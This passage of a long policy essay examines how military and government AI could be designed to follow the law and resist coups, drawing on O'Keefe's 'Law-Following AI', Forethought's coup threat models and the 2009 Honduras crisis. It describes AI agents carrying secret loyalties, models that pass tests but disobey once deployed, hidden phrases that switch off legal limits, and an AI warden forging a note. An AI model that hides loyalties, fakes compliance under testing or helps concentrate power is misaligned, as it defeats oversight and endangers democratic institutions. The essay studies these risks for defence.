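A legislature could fix part of this by letting victims sue the government for what its AI does, and O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest such a measure for the federal government. But money would not restore the prisoner's sight, so they would also bar an AI from posts like the warden's unless its operators had first shown that it rigorously follows the law.

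The AI warden in the example chooses to forge the note without being ordered to do anything illegal. A law-following AI must therefore avoid choosing illegal methods itself, as well as refuse illegal orders. The same would apply to an AI directing a corps on a lawful mission. The prison is an easier case than Rennick's coup in one way, because no serious lawyer would defend the forged note, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel has defended Rennick's deployment.

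Governments could avoid the problem by keeping AI agents out of such posts. The article doesn't rule this out, but it gives several reasons for doubt. Citizens would lose the benefits of better administration, officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might adopt the technology anyway.

### Why law and not the developer's values

A developer could instead train an AI to refuse whatever its own staff consider wrong, but the public may react badly. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused requests for a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google said it had not intended these results, but critics still thought the company was imposing its employees' politics on everyone else. The Pentagon's supporters later made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

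O'Keefe and his co-authors think law is a better source of limits than ethics. In a republic, elected representatives make the law and courts can strike it down. People broadly agree on where to find it (the Constitution, statutes, regulations and case law) and have an established way to settle disputes about its meaning, which they lack for ethics. A model that refused an illegal order would be applying a limit set by law rather than one invented by its maker.

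Even so, a vendor that chose on its own to train its model to follow the law would risk being excluded, as Anthropic was. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal is better because it would make refusing illegal orders the government's own requirement. Congress could fund AI agents for government on condition that they follow the law, and could specify how an agency must prove that they do before deploying them.

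The argument from legitimacy also depends on the country. An AI that faithfully followed a dictatorship's decrees would be an effective tool of repression. *Law-Following AI* limits this argument to democratic societies, so the argument doesn't support using the same design everywhere.

### Rules for military systems

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, bases a similar recommendation on how coups succeed. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withhold their help. AI that outperformed the best human experts could make all of them unnecessary. It could also let a ruler discard his supporters after the coup, and it would weaken strikes and civil disobedience because machines could do the strikers' work.

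The three describe several ways this could happen. Leaders might openly staff an army or government with AI loyal to them alone. Somebody might build in a secret loyalty, so that robots pass every security test and later serve a hidden master. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to invent weapons or hack an army's machines. Plotters might not need to capture the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

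One of their scenarios shows how an army could end up with a disloyal force without anyone planning a coup. Tension with a rival power is rising, and officials are hurrying to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. President Trump's June memorandum left the same question open.

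Forethought recommends that developers explicitly prohibit AI from helping with coups and require it to follow the law. These rules should appear both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in government contracts. Several independent groups should try to make the model break the rules, and auditors should search the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties. AI systems that help build other AI systems should refuse to insert such loyalties.

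Two further rules apply to armed forces. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules would help even if the AI's legal judgement were good. If one company trained the AI in every army vehicle, a single hidden loyalty or mistaken reading of the Insurrection Act would affect all of them. With three equal suppliers, it might affect a third. A third could still be enough for a coup if a few battalions can carry one out, so the limit on any one person's command matters as well.

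Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but they reply that nobody can unilaterally remove some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms. The dispute with Anthropic makes this less reassuring, because Defense Secretary Hegseth excluded the company when he could not make it drop its limits.

### Which laws, and how strictly

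O'Keefe and his co-authors present their article as the start of a research programme and leave open much of what an engineer would need to know. They don't think an AI agent has to obey every law, because it matters far more that the agent doesn't commit murder or violate the Constitution than that it doesn't jaywalk. They suggest starting with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and with basic tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm.

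The exact list could decide the outcome in Rennick's case. His deployment is illegal because he has no authority for it, though he doesn't order his machines to kill anyone. An AI whose list covered only murder, torture and similar crimes might take the corps to Washington. The list would therefore have to include the rules on who may deploy troops inside the country, which are less familiar than the rule against murder and harder to apply.

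Davidson treats an order that is lawful at home but breaks international law as a separate hard case. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make their firmest demand of AI that exercises the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, policing and imprisonment. A corps clearing protesters from the streets of Washington would be doing something close to police work, so their reasoning plainly applies to it. It is less clear what they would require of the same corps in a foreign war.

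Designers must also decide how much legal risk the AI may take. An AI that refused whenever an order might conceivably be illegal would be useless, as O'Keefe recognised in his 2022 posts. One simple way to set the limit is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an order is illegal. The AI should refuse when

*p* × (cost of false obedience) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of false refusal).

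Suppose that wrongly occupying the Capitol would be nine times as bad as wrongly staying in barracks. The AI should then refuse if it puts the chance of illegality above 10 per cent. For an order to shoot down incoming missiles, wrongly refusing might be nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, so the AI should obey unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that the order is illegal. A single threshold for all orders would be wrong for at least one of these cases. Whoever decides how bad each error would be strongly influences what the AI will refuse, and the calculation is only as good as the AI's estimate of the chance that the order is illegal.

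The article also argues for allowing some disobedience because legal systems evolve partly through people breaking laws. That is plausible for lunch-counter protesters, but it is hard to see why anyone would want military forces to help the law evolve by breaking it. The article leaves open how the AI should work out what the law is, and whether Congress could make it reject the president's interpretation.

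Governments may not want any AI that can refuse orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that such a machine would hold the ultimate power to decide, which no state would give up. It also notes that several states have claimed machines can outperform people as moral experts, but a machine that must always agree with its user has little chance to apply that expertise.

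"Ultimate" overstates the AI's power. An AI that refuses to move a corps gains no authority to send it elsewhere. The commander can still turn to human troops, ask superiors to clarify the order, or go to court. These alternatives are adequate for an order to occupy the Capitol, because a lawful occupation can usually wait. They help much less during a missile attack, when a delay may have the same effect as a final decision.

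### Compliance that is only apparent

In a 2025 critique of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado objected that an AI might only appear to comply. If it could tell when it was being tested, it might refuse every illegal order in the tests and then carry one out in the field. The proof that Congress demanded before deployment would then be worthless, and it might even do harm if people concluded from it that they no longer needed human officers to stop a coup.

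The proposal's supporters had already acknowledged much of this. *Law-Following AI* accepts that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced AI will keep to the limits its developers set. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an AI would obey the law as carefully when unsupervised as when watched, and how to rule out a secret phrase that would let a user switch off its legal limits.

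They could reply that an obedient AI has the same problem. Forethought's robots with a secret loyalty would pass a test of obedience to the president as easily as a test of obedience to the law, so a government that can't verify obedience to the law can't verify obedience to the president either. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against giving a corps to AI at all than for having the AI follow a different rule.

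O'Keefe and his co-authors would also put the burden of proof on the government. If an agency had no reliable way to show that its AI followed the law, it could not use that AI in a sensitive post. This rule is sound, but it would be hardest to uphold when a rival was deploying similar weapons and generals wanted theirs quickly. Forethought's scenario of the hurried robot army begins in those conditions.

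### Lawful orders that concentrate power

An AI that complied perfectly with the law could still remove a safeguard. Davidson gives the example of a lawful order to put a whole automated military under the control of a single terminal. No human in that military can stop a unit as it carries out an order, so the remaining safeguard is that anyone who wants to use the whole force needs many officers to cooperate. An AI that cared only about legality would build the terminal, and whoever controlled it could then use the whole force without those officers.

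Forethought describes a similar gap inside an AI company. The company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The AI engineers will then obey an instruction to put a secret loyalty into the next generation of models if no law forbids it. If the army later buys those models, they will still have the secret loyalty.

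Legislators could close some of these gaps by changing the law. If Congress enacted Forethought's rule that nobody may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, the order to build the terminal would become illegal and a law-following AI would refuse it. The AI would need no theory of legitimate power, because elected representatives would have set the limit. But Congress would have to foresee the danger before anyone gave the order. A president with a compliant majority could also have the rule repealed before giving the order, and the AI would then build the terminal.

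Others would have the AI consider legitimacy as well as law. It might check whether the person gaining power had used a fair process, and whether anyone could later hold him to account or reverse the change. The terminal would do badly on accountability and reversibility even if the order was lawful. *Law-Following AI* allows for this approach, since it doesn't claim that law should be the only limit on an AI beyond its user's wishes. Forethought's rule against helping with coups is also separate from its rule that AI should follow the law.

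The developers' early published rules on legality did not go this far. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training, told the model to prefer responses least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". O'Keefe and his co-authors report that OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which set out how its models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws and forbade them from "directly taking illegal actions". Neither rule would stop an AI from building a terminal that was legal.

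These rules also did not settle what a military model should do. Anthropic used its principles to train a chatbot, and OpenAI wrote its document for the models behind its products. Companies revise such texts, and they can agree to different terms with an army, as Anthropic did for its national security customers. A published rule about legitimacy would therefore protect against a coup only if it governed the model the army used.

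The choice between these designs shows up in the cases where law and legitimacy come apart.

| Order | AI that obeys its commander | AI that follows the law | AI that also weighs legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palmer orders the killing of her opponent | obeys | refuses | refuses |
| Rennick orders the occupation of the Capitol, with no decision by the president | obeys, unless a superior stops him | refuses | refuses |
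| A lawful order to build the single terminal | obeys | obeys | may refuse |
| A lawful emergency deployment that looks like a power grab | obeys | obeys | may refuse, wrongly |

The last row shows the drawback of the third design. An elected president might have good reasons for an emergency deployment that she could not reveal, and an AI that refused the order because it suspected her motives might leave the capital undefended. Human soldiers have no discretion to refuse on those grounds, as Captain Rockwood's court-martial confirmed.

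Weighing legitimacy would also require somebody at the developer or the Pentagon to write the test, since no statute defines a legitimate amount of power. Relying on law was meant to avoid that problem. A court could correct an AI that misread the Insurrection Act, but it is much less clear who could correct one that misjudged whether a lawful government deserved its powers.

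## The case for deferring to courts and legal officers

An AI that refuses illegal orders needs some way of deciding which orders are illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and his co-authors consider letting the AI rely on its own judgement, but find it more appealing to have it predict how a court would decide. Davidson asks whether it should instead defer to human legal authorities. These options amount to three decision rules:

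- Own judgement: the AI reads the statutes and cases itself and refuses an order that it finds too likely to be illegal.
- Prediction: the AI estimates how a court would rule and refuses an order that the court would probably hold illegal.
- Deference: designers name an authority, such as a court or the OLC. The AI obeys orders that the authority has found lawful and refuses those it has found unlawful, whatever the AI itself thinks. A standing instruction covers orders on which the authority has not ruled.

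The three rules differ in how the AI sets *p*, the probability that an order is illegal, which it weighs against the harm of wrongly obeying and the harm of wrongly refusing. The AI bases *p* on its own reading of the law under the own-judgement rule, and on how it expects the court to rule under the prediction rule. Under deference, the authority's ruling sets *p* to zero or one, so the harm of either mistake no longer affects the result.

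An AI using its own judgement refuses General Rennick's order despite the OLC memo backing it, because it finds the memo's reasoning unsound and has no evidence that the president has invoked the Insurrection Act. An AI that predicts how courts would rule also refuses if it expects the Supreme Court to find the same faults. But it might expect judges to call the deployment a political question and decline to rule, as the judge did in *United States v. New*, which would leave it with no ruling to predict.

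A deferring AI's behavior depends on whom its designers told it to defer to and what they told it to accept. If it must accept the OLC's conclusion that a whole deployment is lawful, the corps goes to Washington. If it must accept only the office's reading of the statute, it must agree that the Act would permit such a deployment, but it can still insist on seeing the president's decision and proclamation. It would then hold the corps back until Rennick produced those documents, whether real or forged.

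If the designers told the AI to defer to the courts, it would have no ruling to follow in this case and would fall back on its standing instruction. If that instruction were to obey when no court has ruled, the corps would go to Washington. An instruction to refuse would stop nearly everything an army does, because courts seldom rule on orders in advance. The designers would need different rules for different kinds of orders, perhaps letting the AI carry out routine ones but making it wait for a ruling before it used force at home.

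### Why a machine should accept someone else's ruling

Legal systems already have people whose job is to settle what the law means. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the Supreme Court held that it is for judges "to say what the law is", and most American lawyers accept this. Within the executive branch, the president can issue binding interpretations, a power that presidents usually leave to the attorney general, who leaves it to the Office of Legal Counsel. An AI that overrode these people would claim an authority that no constitution gives it.

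O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that an AI reasoning from first principles could arrive at "radically unorthodox" views of the law, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. When a scholar publishes an eccentric theory of the Insurrection Act, other lawyers argue with him, but an AI with the same theory might halt a corps before anyone had heard the argument. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) expects that legal doctrine could become "centralized and brittle" as AI agents do more of the interpreting.

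Deference is also easier to check. *Law-Following AI* notes that outsiders need some way to tell whether an AI is trying in good faith to follow the law or merely rationalising. That is hard when the AI relies on its own reading of the law. When a court has ruled, an inspector only has to compare the ruling with what the AI did.

Officials can also be questioned and removed. The Senate must confirm the head of the OLC, congressional committees can call him to testify, and a president can dismiss him. Higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling. A senator or a reporter might discover that the head of the OLC is an associate of Rennick's. But Rennick needs only hours, and these checks take days or months.

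A bigger weakness is that the OLC's authority comes from the president. An AI that deferred to the office would give no protection against a self-coup, because a president could appoint a head who would approve any presidential order. Having the AI defer to the courts instead would help, but some constitutional scholars hold that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself. If they are right, Congress may be unable to make the executive's AI reject the president's reading.

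Engineers have started to propose systems that would apply human rulings automatically. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe an architecture that registers each AI system under an identified legal person and checks its acts against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. If a court forbade a deployment in the morning, the AI would apply the ban that afternoon. But such a system can apply only existing rulings, and a plotter would probably try something no court had yet ruled on.

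### Predicting what a court would hold

When no court has ruled on a question, an AI could predict how one would rule. Justice Holmes called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for what he does. Many legal philosophers reject this as an account of what law is, but an AI could still use prediction as a practical method, because it ties the AI's conclusions to what human judges would decide.

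Federal judges already do something similar. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the judge often has to apply state law. If the state's decisions don't settle the point, the judge uses the past decisions and reasoning of the state's highest court to estimate how it would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). A judge would be acting improperly if they predicted a result on the ground that the justice with the deciding vote takes bribes, even if the prediction were accurate.

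O'Keefe and his co-authors want the same restriction on an AI, which must not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to grant it a pardon. These acts might change the outcome of a case, but they don't make the conduct legal. Without the restriction, a powerful AI could count an order as lawful by planning to corrupt the trial. The restriction has to go further in a coup, because judges may rule differently once Rennick's vehicles surround the Capitol. The AI should therefore predict how they would have ruled beforehand.

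It is harder to say whether an AI that predicts court rulings should consider judges' known philosophies. Doing so makes its predictions more accurate, and there is nothing corrupt about a judge having a philosophy. But if the AI considers them, a president could change what every military system treats as lawful by appointing one justice, before the court had decided anything. If it ignores them, it is predicting how an idealised court would rule, and its forecast will look much like its own opinion of the legal arguments.

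The method also fails where no court is likely to rule. *Law-Following AI* quotes the legal scholar Trevor Morrison's observation that the OLC handles many questions "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning a form that judges will decide. Questions about when a president may use troops are often of this kind. Suppose an AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that judges would decline to rule on an order, a 30 per cent chance that they would hold it illegal and a 10 per cent chance that they would uphold it. If the AI treats a refusal to rule as permission, the chance of illegality is 30 per cent. If it considers only the cases in which judges do rule, the chance is 75 per cent. If wrongly obeying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the AI would obey at 30 per cent and refuse at 75 per cent.

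Designers could tell the AI to predict how a court would rule if it were able to hear the case. O'Keefe proposed something similar in 2022, a fair tribunal that knew all the facts. But if judges have always avoided a question, there are few decisions on which to base a prediction, and the AI must rely on its own reading of the law. This is true of much of the law on who may send troops where, so the practical choice there is between the AI's judgement and that of the executive's lawyers.

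### Honduras, June 2009

A crisis in Honduras shows what can happen when an army and the recognised interpreters of the law take the same side. On 23 March 2009 President Manuel Zelaya called a public vote on whether to add a fourth ballot box to the November elections, to ask voters if they wanted an assembly to rewrite the constitution. His opponents thought he wanted to stay in power. As the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later explained in a judgment, the constitution barred presidents from re-election and anyone from amending that rule.

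An administrative court suspended the vote on 27 May. Zelaya had by then replaced it with an "opinion poll" on much the same question, and two days later the court extended its ban to any measure with the same effect. He still ordered General Romeo Vásquez Velásquez, head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to take charge of the ballot boxes, but the general refused. Zelaya dismissed him on 24 June, and the Supreme Court annulled the dismissal the next day, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Honduras*. When the electoral tribunal had the poll materials seized and stored on an air force base, Zelaya and his supporters went there and took them back.

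According to the Law Library of Congress' *Constitutional Law Issues*, written that August, the chief prosecutor then accused Zelaya of treason, abuse of authority and other crimes, and the Supreme Court assigned the case to one of its justices, who issued a sealed warrant on 26 June to arrest the president and search his home. At about five in the morning on 28 June, soldiers stormed the presidential residence, seized Zelaya in his pyjamas and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress heard a supposed letter of resignation, which Zelaya denied signing. It then removed him and installed the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, in his place.

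The Supreme Court announced the same day that the armed forces had acted "in defense of the rule of law" and on a competent judge's order. But within hours the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body of the Americas, condemned what it called a coup, demanded Zelaya's return and refused to recognise any resulting government in *CP/RES. 953 (1700/09)* (2009). The UN General Assembly also called it a coup in *Situation in Honduras* (2009). On 4 July the OAS member states suspended Honduras from the organisation in *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009).

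The legal dispute differs for each step. The Law Library concluded that the Supreme Court had power to try a sitting president and to call on the armed forces to carry out its orders. In an interview excerpted by The American Conservative, Justice Rosalinda Cruz insisted that the army had only executed an arrest order. But military leaders had spoken of an order to *remove* Zelaya, according to JURIST's *Honduras president removed from country* (2009), and the warrant covered only arrest and search. The Inter-American Commission also heard claims that no warrant existed when the soldiers arrived.

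Nobody has found a court order in these records for the flight to Costa Rica, and Article 102 of the constitution forbids expelling any Honduran. Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, concluded that the army had exceeded its warrant and broken the constitution. The army's lawyers defended the flight as necessary, arguing that bringing Zelaya before a judge would have set off violence and endangered many lives, including his own.

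Congress's part is the most doubtful. Honduras had repealed its impeachment clause in 2003, and the constitution gave Congress no express power to remove a president. It did let Congress "approve or disapprove" the executive's conduct and interpret the constitution by a two-thirds vote. The Law Library inferred that Congress had read "disapprove" to include removal. In a cable reproduced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *WikiLeaks-CCR Analysis of US Government Cables on Honduras Coup*, however, the US embassy in Honduras reported that the army, the Supreme Court and Congress had conspired. Americas Quarterly noted that the embassy still accepted that Zelaya might have broken the law himself.

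### What the three rules would have done

Suppose an AI had run the Honduran army that month, and its designers had told it either to defer to the country's Supreme Court or to predict how the court would rule. It would have faced several orders, and under either instruction its answers would have differed between them.

| Order | Own judgement | Prediction | Deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
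| Look after the ballot boxes | probably refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Arrest Zelaya | probably obeys, if it sees the warrant | obeys | obeys, if it sees the warrant |
| Fly him to Costa Rica | refuses | may obey | refuses, because the warrant does not cover it |
| Serve Micheletti as president | depends on its reading of "disapprove" | obeys | obeys |

In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras ordered the military to distribute ballot boxes for a poll that a court had blocked. His office argued that the poll was non-binding and therefore neither a referendum nor a plebiscite. An AI that judged the order's lawfulness for itself could have accepted this argument and helped him defy the court.

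Predicting how the court would rule works worst for the flight that expelled the president. A careful reader of Article 102 would refuse to take part. But an AI trying to predict the actual Supreme Court's ruling, two days after the court had secretly ordered the president's arrest, might have expected it to tolerate the expulsion. The court's public statement of 28 June, which defended "the actions taken today" without mentioning any excess, would have supported that forecast. An AI predicting how an idealised court would rule would have avoided the mistake, but only by interpreting the article for itself.

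Deference would have produced a better result in the case of Zelaya's flight out of Honduras than critics of the Honduran court might expect, provided the AI followed the warrant to the letter. The warrant ordered his arrest, so the AI would have held him in Honduras for a judge. An AI that deferred more loosely, by trusting the generals' account of what the court wanted, would have put him on the plane.

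But under every version of deference to that court, the AI would have accepted Micheletti's command from the first day, because the court called his accession a constitutional succession. His government imposed a curfew at once, and the Inter-American Commission found that the security forces' excessive force against demonstrators left at least seven people dead. The AI would have taken its orders from that government, though deference would not have made it carry out each of those acts, since many of the arrests lacked a warrant.

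The designers could have named a different authority, such as the OAS. The AI would then have refused to serve Micheletti, but few armies would let a foreign body veto who commands them. Honduran judges also disagreed with one another, and an AI that counted only the Supreme Court's view would have missed the dissent. The authorities disciplined and dismissed judges who had opposed the coup, and in 2015 the Inter-American Court ruled that Honduras had violated their rights, according to the American Society of International Law.

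### Designs between judgement and deference

An AI could treat a ruling as strong evidence rather than the final word. To use invented numbers, suppose that before seeing the OLC memo, the AI thinks Rennick's deployment is 80 per cent likely to be illegal, and that an honest OLC would approve 90 per cent of lawful deployments and 5 per cent of illegal ones. By Bayes' rule, the memo's approval should cut the AI's estimate to about 18 per cent. But a one-in-five chance that a plotter controls the office and would approve anything would remove most of the memo's value as evidence, because the same approval would then cut the estimate only to 51 per cent.

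This approach uses the AI's own legal judgement in every case, which supporters of deference wanted to avoid. Three other designs keep deference as the normal rule, with specific limits.

Under deference that lapses, the AI would accept a ruling unless it was plainly unreasoned, for example because it cited no law or ignored a condition written into the statute. The AI would reject a one-line memo declaring that a general may do whatever he wants. But a competent lawyer could probably still get a bad conclusion accepted by writing a polished argument for it. Davidson's AI finds the OLC memo unsound, which is a much weaker complaint than finding it unreasoned, so the memo would pass. The Honduran warrant would also have passed, since it rested on a detailed complaint from the chief prosecutor.

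An AI that demanded full reasons for every ruling might ignore a genuine court order to halt, because judges facing an emergency often issue short orders and explain them later. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring reasons only for rulings that permit force inside the country, and having the AI obey any verified court order to stop. A plotter with a friendly judge could then immobilise the army but not deploy it.

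The AI could be required to get approval from two bodies, such as the OLC and a panel of judges, before it deployed inside the country. With the same invented numbers, and a separate one-in-five chance that a plotter controls each body, two approvals would lower the estimated chance that the order is illegal from 80 per cent to about 21 per cent. If a plotter who controls one body always controls the other too, the estimate falls only to about 49 per cent, hardly better than with a single approval. The second body is therefore useful only if the people who captured the first would have trouble capturing it.

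In Honduras, the formally separate Supreme Court and Congress both backed Zelaya's removal. The US embassy reported that the country's institutions agreed almost unanimously that he had abused his powers, in a passage printed in the Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks on Latin America* (2010). A rule requiring two bodies to agree would have let Micheletti take command. *Law-Following AI* suggests using a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. This would better protect independence because a plotter could not know in advance whom to bribe or threaten. It would also keep any one judge from steering every system.

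Either body could also block a lawful deployment during a real insurrection by refusing approval or failing to answer. American federal courts decide actual disputes and do not give advisory opinions, so Congress would have to create a procedure that the courts accepted as a genuine case, or set up a separate legal body.

The AI could hold a doubtful order for a fixed time, perhaps six hours, while it sought a ruling. Such a delay could have affected the flight that took Zelaya out of Honduras. A petition on his behalf, based on Article 102, reached the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on 30 June, two days after he was flown abroad. If an AI had kept him in custody in Honduras, the judges would have had to rule while their decision could still stop the flight. Foreign governments were also following the crisis. The OAS's *Situation in Honduras* (2009) shows that its Permanent Council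 had taken it up on 26 June, at the Honduran government's request.

The delay helps only if someone besides the commander hears about the order. The Honduran warrant was secret, and Rennick plans to jam Congress's communications. The AI would therefore have to notify several offices through channels the commander did not control, which creates a security risk in a genuine operation. Waiting can also do harm. The army's lawyers claimed that holding Zelaya in Honduras would have led to bloodshed, which was convenient for them but may have been true. Designers would have to exempt missile defence and similar tasks from the delay, and a commander would then have a reason to describe his order as one of them.

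They would also have to decide what the AI does if nobody answers within the six hours. If it then obeys, Rennick only has to keep the judges from replying. If it keeps refusing, anyone who can cut its communications can keep the army in barracks.

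## The case for refusing only in clear cases and keeping people in command posts

Deference causes the most trouble when lawyers could reasonably disagree about an order. An order to shell a parliament in session is clearly unlawful, even without a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel. Designers could therefore let the AI judge legality for itself only when an order is as clearly unlawful as that, and leave all other cases to people.

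Under this middle position, the AI would refuse manifestly unlawful orders, whoever gave them and whatever legal opinion came with them. It would normally obey all others. If it seriously doubted an order that was not plainly illegal, it would either report the doubt to someone other than the commander or stand down, taking no new action until people had settled the matter. Such a narrow rule would fail to stop some coups, so its supporters would naturally also want armed forces to keep people in posts from which they can stop one.

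### Recognising a clear case

Some unlawful orders are easy to recognise from the act and the target, such as an order to fire on a sitting legislature or arrest its members to prevent a vote. Congress could list these orders in a statute short enough for every commander to learn, which would answer part of the Pentagon's complaint about unpredictable software. Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches at West Point, suggests another way to write such rules, in which military experts and AI companies would draft a code of behaviour together and use it to train models built for the armed forces, according to Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟*.

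An order that is clearly unlawful can become hard to recognize as unlawful as it passes down the chain of command. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) describes how each level of an army breaks its orders into smaller ones, so that "Take and hold this island" becomes thousands of instructions like steering a ship to a set of coordinates. An order to seize the Capitol would reach each vehicle as a route and a parking place, neither of which is manifestly unlawful. The refusal rule therefore has to govern the AI that sees the whole plan, and it is useless if a plotter can bypass that AI and give the vehicles orders directly.

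General Rennick's coordinating AI does see the whole plan. His order to occupy the Capitol and jam Congress's communications on his own authority would probably count as a clear case without the OLC memo. The memo might change that, because a person of ordinary understanding could believe the Justice Department knows the law. The AI would then report its doubt or stand down.

### Deriving the threshold

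The comparison of costs that suits a law-following AI also gives the middle position a threshold. With *p* again the probability that the order is illegal, *C1* the cost of false refusal and *C2* the cost of false obedience, refusal is better when

*pC2* > (1 − *p*)*C1*.

Adding *pC1* to both sides gives *p*(*C1* + *C2*) > *C1*, and therefore

*p* > *C1*/(*C1* + *C2*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

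The first example is a domestic order, and its numbers are illustrative. A commander tells an automated battalion to clear a legislature's chamber during a session because, he says, someone has planted a bomb. If he is telling the truth and the AI refuses, the police have to do the job more slowly, so let *C1* be 5. If he is lying and the AI obeys, the government may fall, so let *C2* be 95. The AI should then refuse if it puts the chance that the order is illegal above 5 per cent.

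In wartime, the same AI is ordered to destroy a convoy that the commander identifies as missile launchers about to fire on a crowded port. The AI has some doubt about whether the vehicles are military. Suppose the harm from wrongly refusing is 80, because the missiles would hit the port, and the harm from wrongly obeying is 20. The AI should now refuse only if it thinks the order is more than 80 per cent likely to be illegal. If it thought each order was 30 per cent likely to be illegal, it should refuse to clear the chamber but attack the convoy.

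This is a problem for the middle position, because refusing only manifestly unlawful orders amounts to a threshold close to 100 per cent, while the formula puts the threshold for the legislature at 5 per cent. One answer is that nobody should trust an AI's estimate of *p* to within a few percentage points, so a 5 per cent threshold would make it refuse more or less at random.

A better answer is that the AI can also pause. Suppose that pausing does harm *D* whether or not the order is lawful, and that people then settle the question correctly. Pausing is better than obeying when *D* is less than *pC2*, and better than refusing when *D* is less than (1 − *p*)*C1*. If *D* is 1 for a ten-minute pause to call the legislature's presiding officer, the AI should obey when *p* is below about 1 per cent, pause when it is between 1 and 80 per cent, and refuse only above 80. The middle position recommends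 roughly this. But in the convoy case, the launchers would fire before anyone could answer, so pausing would amount to refusing.

An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a similar set of choices for a system that can no longer rely on its inputs. The system can act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. A human with better data can resolve that problem. But handing over the decision may not help when the doubt is about who holds command, because the humans themselves may disagree about it.

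### Why standing down is not neutral

The calculation above assumes that a pause does little harm and that an honest person makes the decision afterward. Both assumptions may be false when two people claim to lead the country. Standing down then helps whichever side can win without the machines, so it isn't neutral. That may be the side that already holds the government buildings, the side with loyal human troops, or the side with a foreign ally whose forces nobody at home can halt.

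Suppose a US president has lost an election. His term ends at noon on 20 January, and the winner takes the oath in the Capitol while police guard the doors. An hour later the loser produces a forged court ruling that voids the result, and he orders the automated corps to clear the building. The winner orders it to stay in barracks. The AI can't tell who is president, so it stands down. The loser has a few hundred loyal guards, too few to take the Capitol. By evening the court has disowned the ruling, and officials are taking orders from the winner. Standing down has saved the constitution because the loser couldn't take the Capitol without the automated corps.

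Suppose a country's interior minister commands 3,000 human gendarmes, and its army consists of 20,000 machines. One night, while the president is visiting a provincial city, the gendarmes seize the presidential palace, the parliament and the television station. The minister publishes a forged letter of resignation, declares himself acting president and orders the machines to stay put. The real president denies having resigned and orders the machines to retake the parliament. Because there are two claimants, the AI stands down, which is all the minister wanted. When the constitutional court tries to meet the next morning, its judges can enter the building only with the gendarmes' permission.

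The AI followed the same instruction in both countries, but in the second, doing so made a weak force the strongest one left. The more of its army a country automates, the fewer human troops a usurper needs once the machines stop. If a neighbouring government recognised the minister and flew in soldiers to support him, machines that had stopped entirely would not even defend the airport against them.

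A plotter could also cause the halt on purpose. His claim would only have to make the AI unsure, even if it would lose in court, and a forged letter might be enough.

Designers can limit this by deciding what the machines do when they stand down. The machines could accept no new tasks but continue those the last undisputed leader gave them, such as defending the border or guarding the parliament for its members. If a few hundred machines had already been guarding the parliament, the gendarmes would have had to fight their way in. But a usurper who had once held office lawfully could have placed the guard to suit himself while in office.

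Another option is for the law to give command by default to whoever was indisputably in office the day before the dispute, until a named court rules otherwise. That would have defeated the interior minister. In the American case it would have favoured the loser, unless the law also ended his command at noon on 20 January. A machine can easily apply a fixed date, but illnesses, resignations and impeachments don't happen on dates set in advance.

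Nuclear planners have sometimes kept forces able to strike, rather than have them stand down, when national leaders can't be reached. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system passed launch authority to a duty official in that situation. A state that fears an attack on its leaders doesn't want losing contact with them to paralyse its forces. For the same reason, a general staff would resist any rule that let a foreign enemy halt the army by faking a dispute over the succession. A sensible compromise is to stand down from operations inside the country but keep defending it against attack from outside, although that distinction would be hard to apply in a civil war with foreign troops on one side.

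### Making people the safeguard

If automation is dangerous because it leaves nobody to disobey, as Amodei argued, the obvious remedy is to keep people in command posts. People can notice that an order is wrong even when no rule covers it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol and declined to report it as a confirmed attack, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*.

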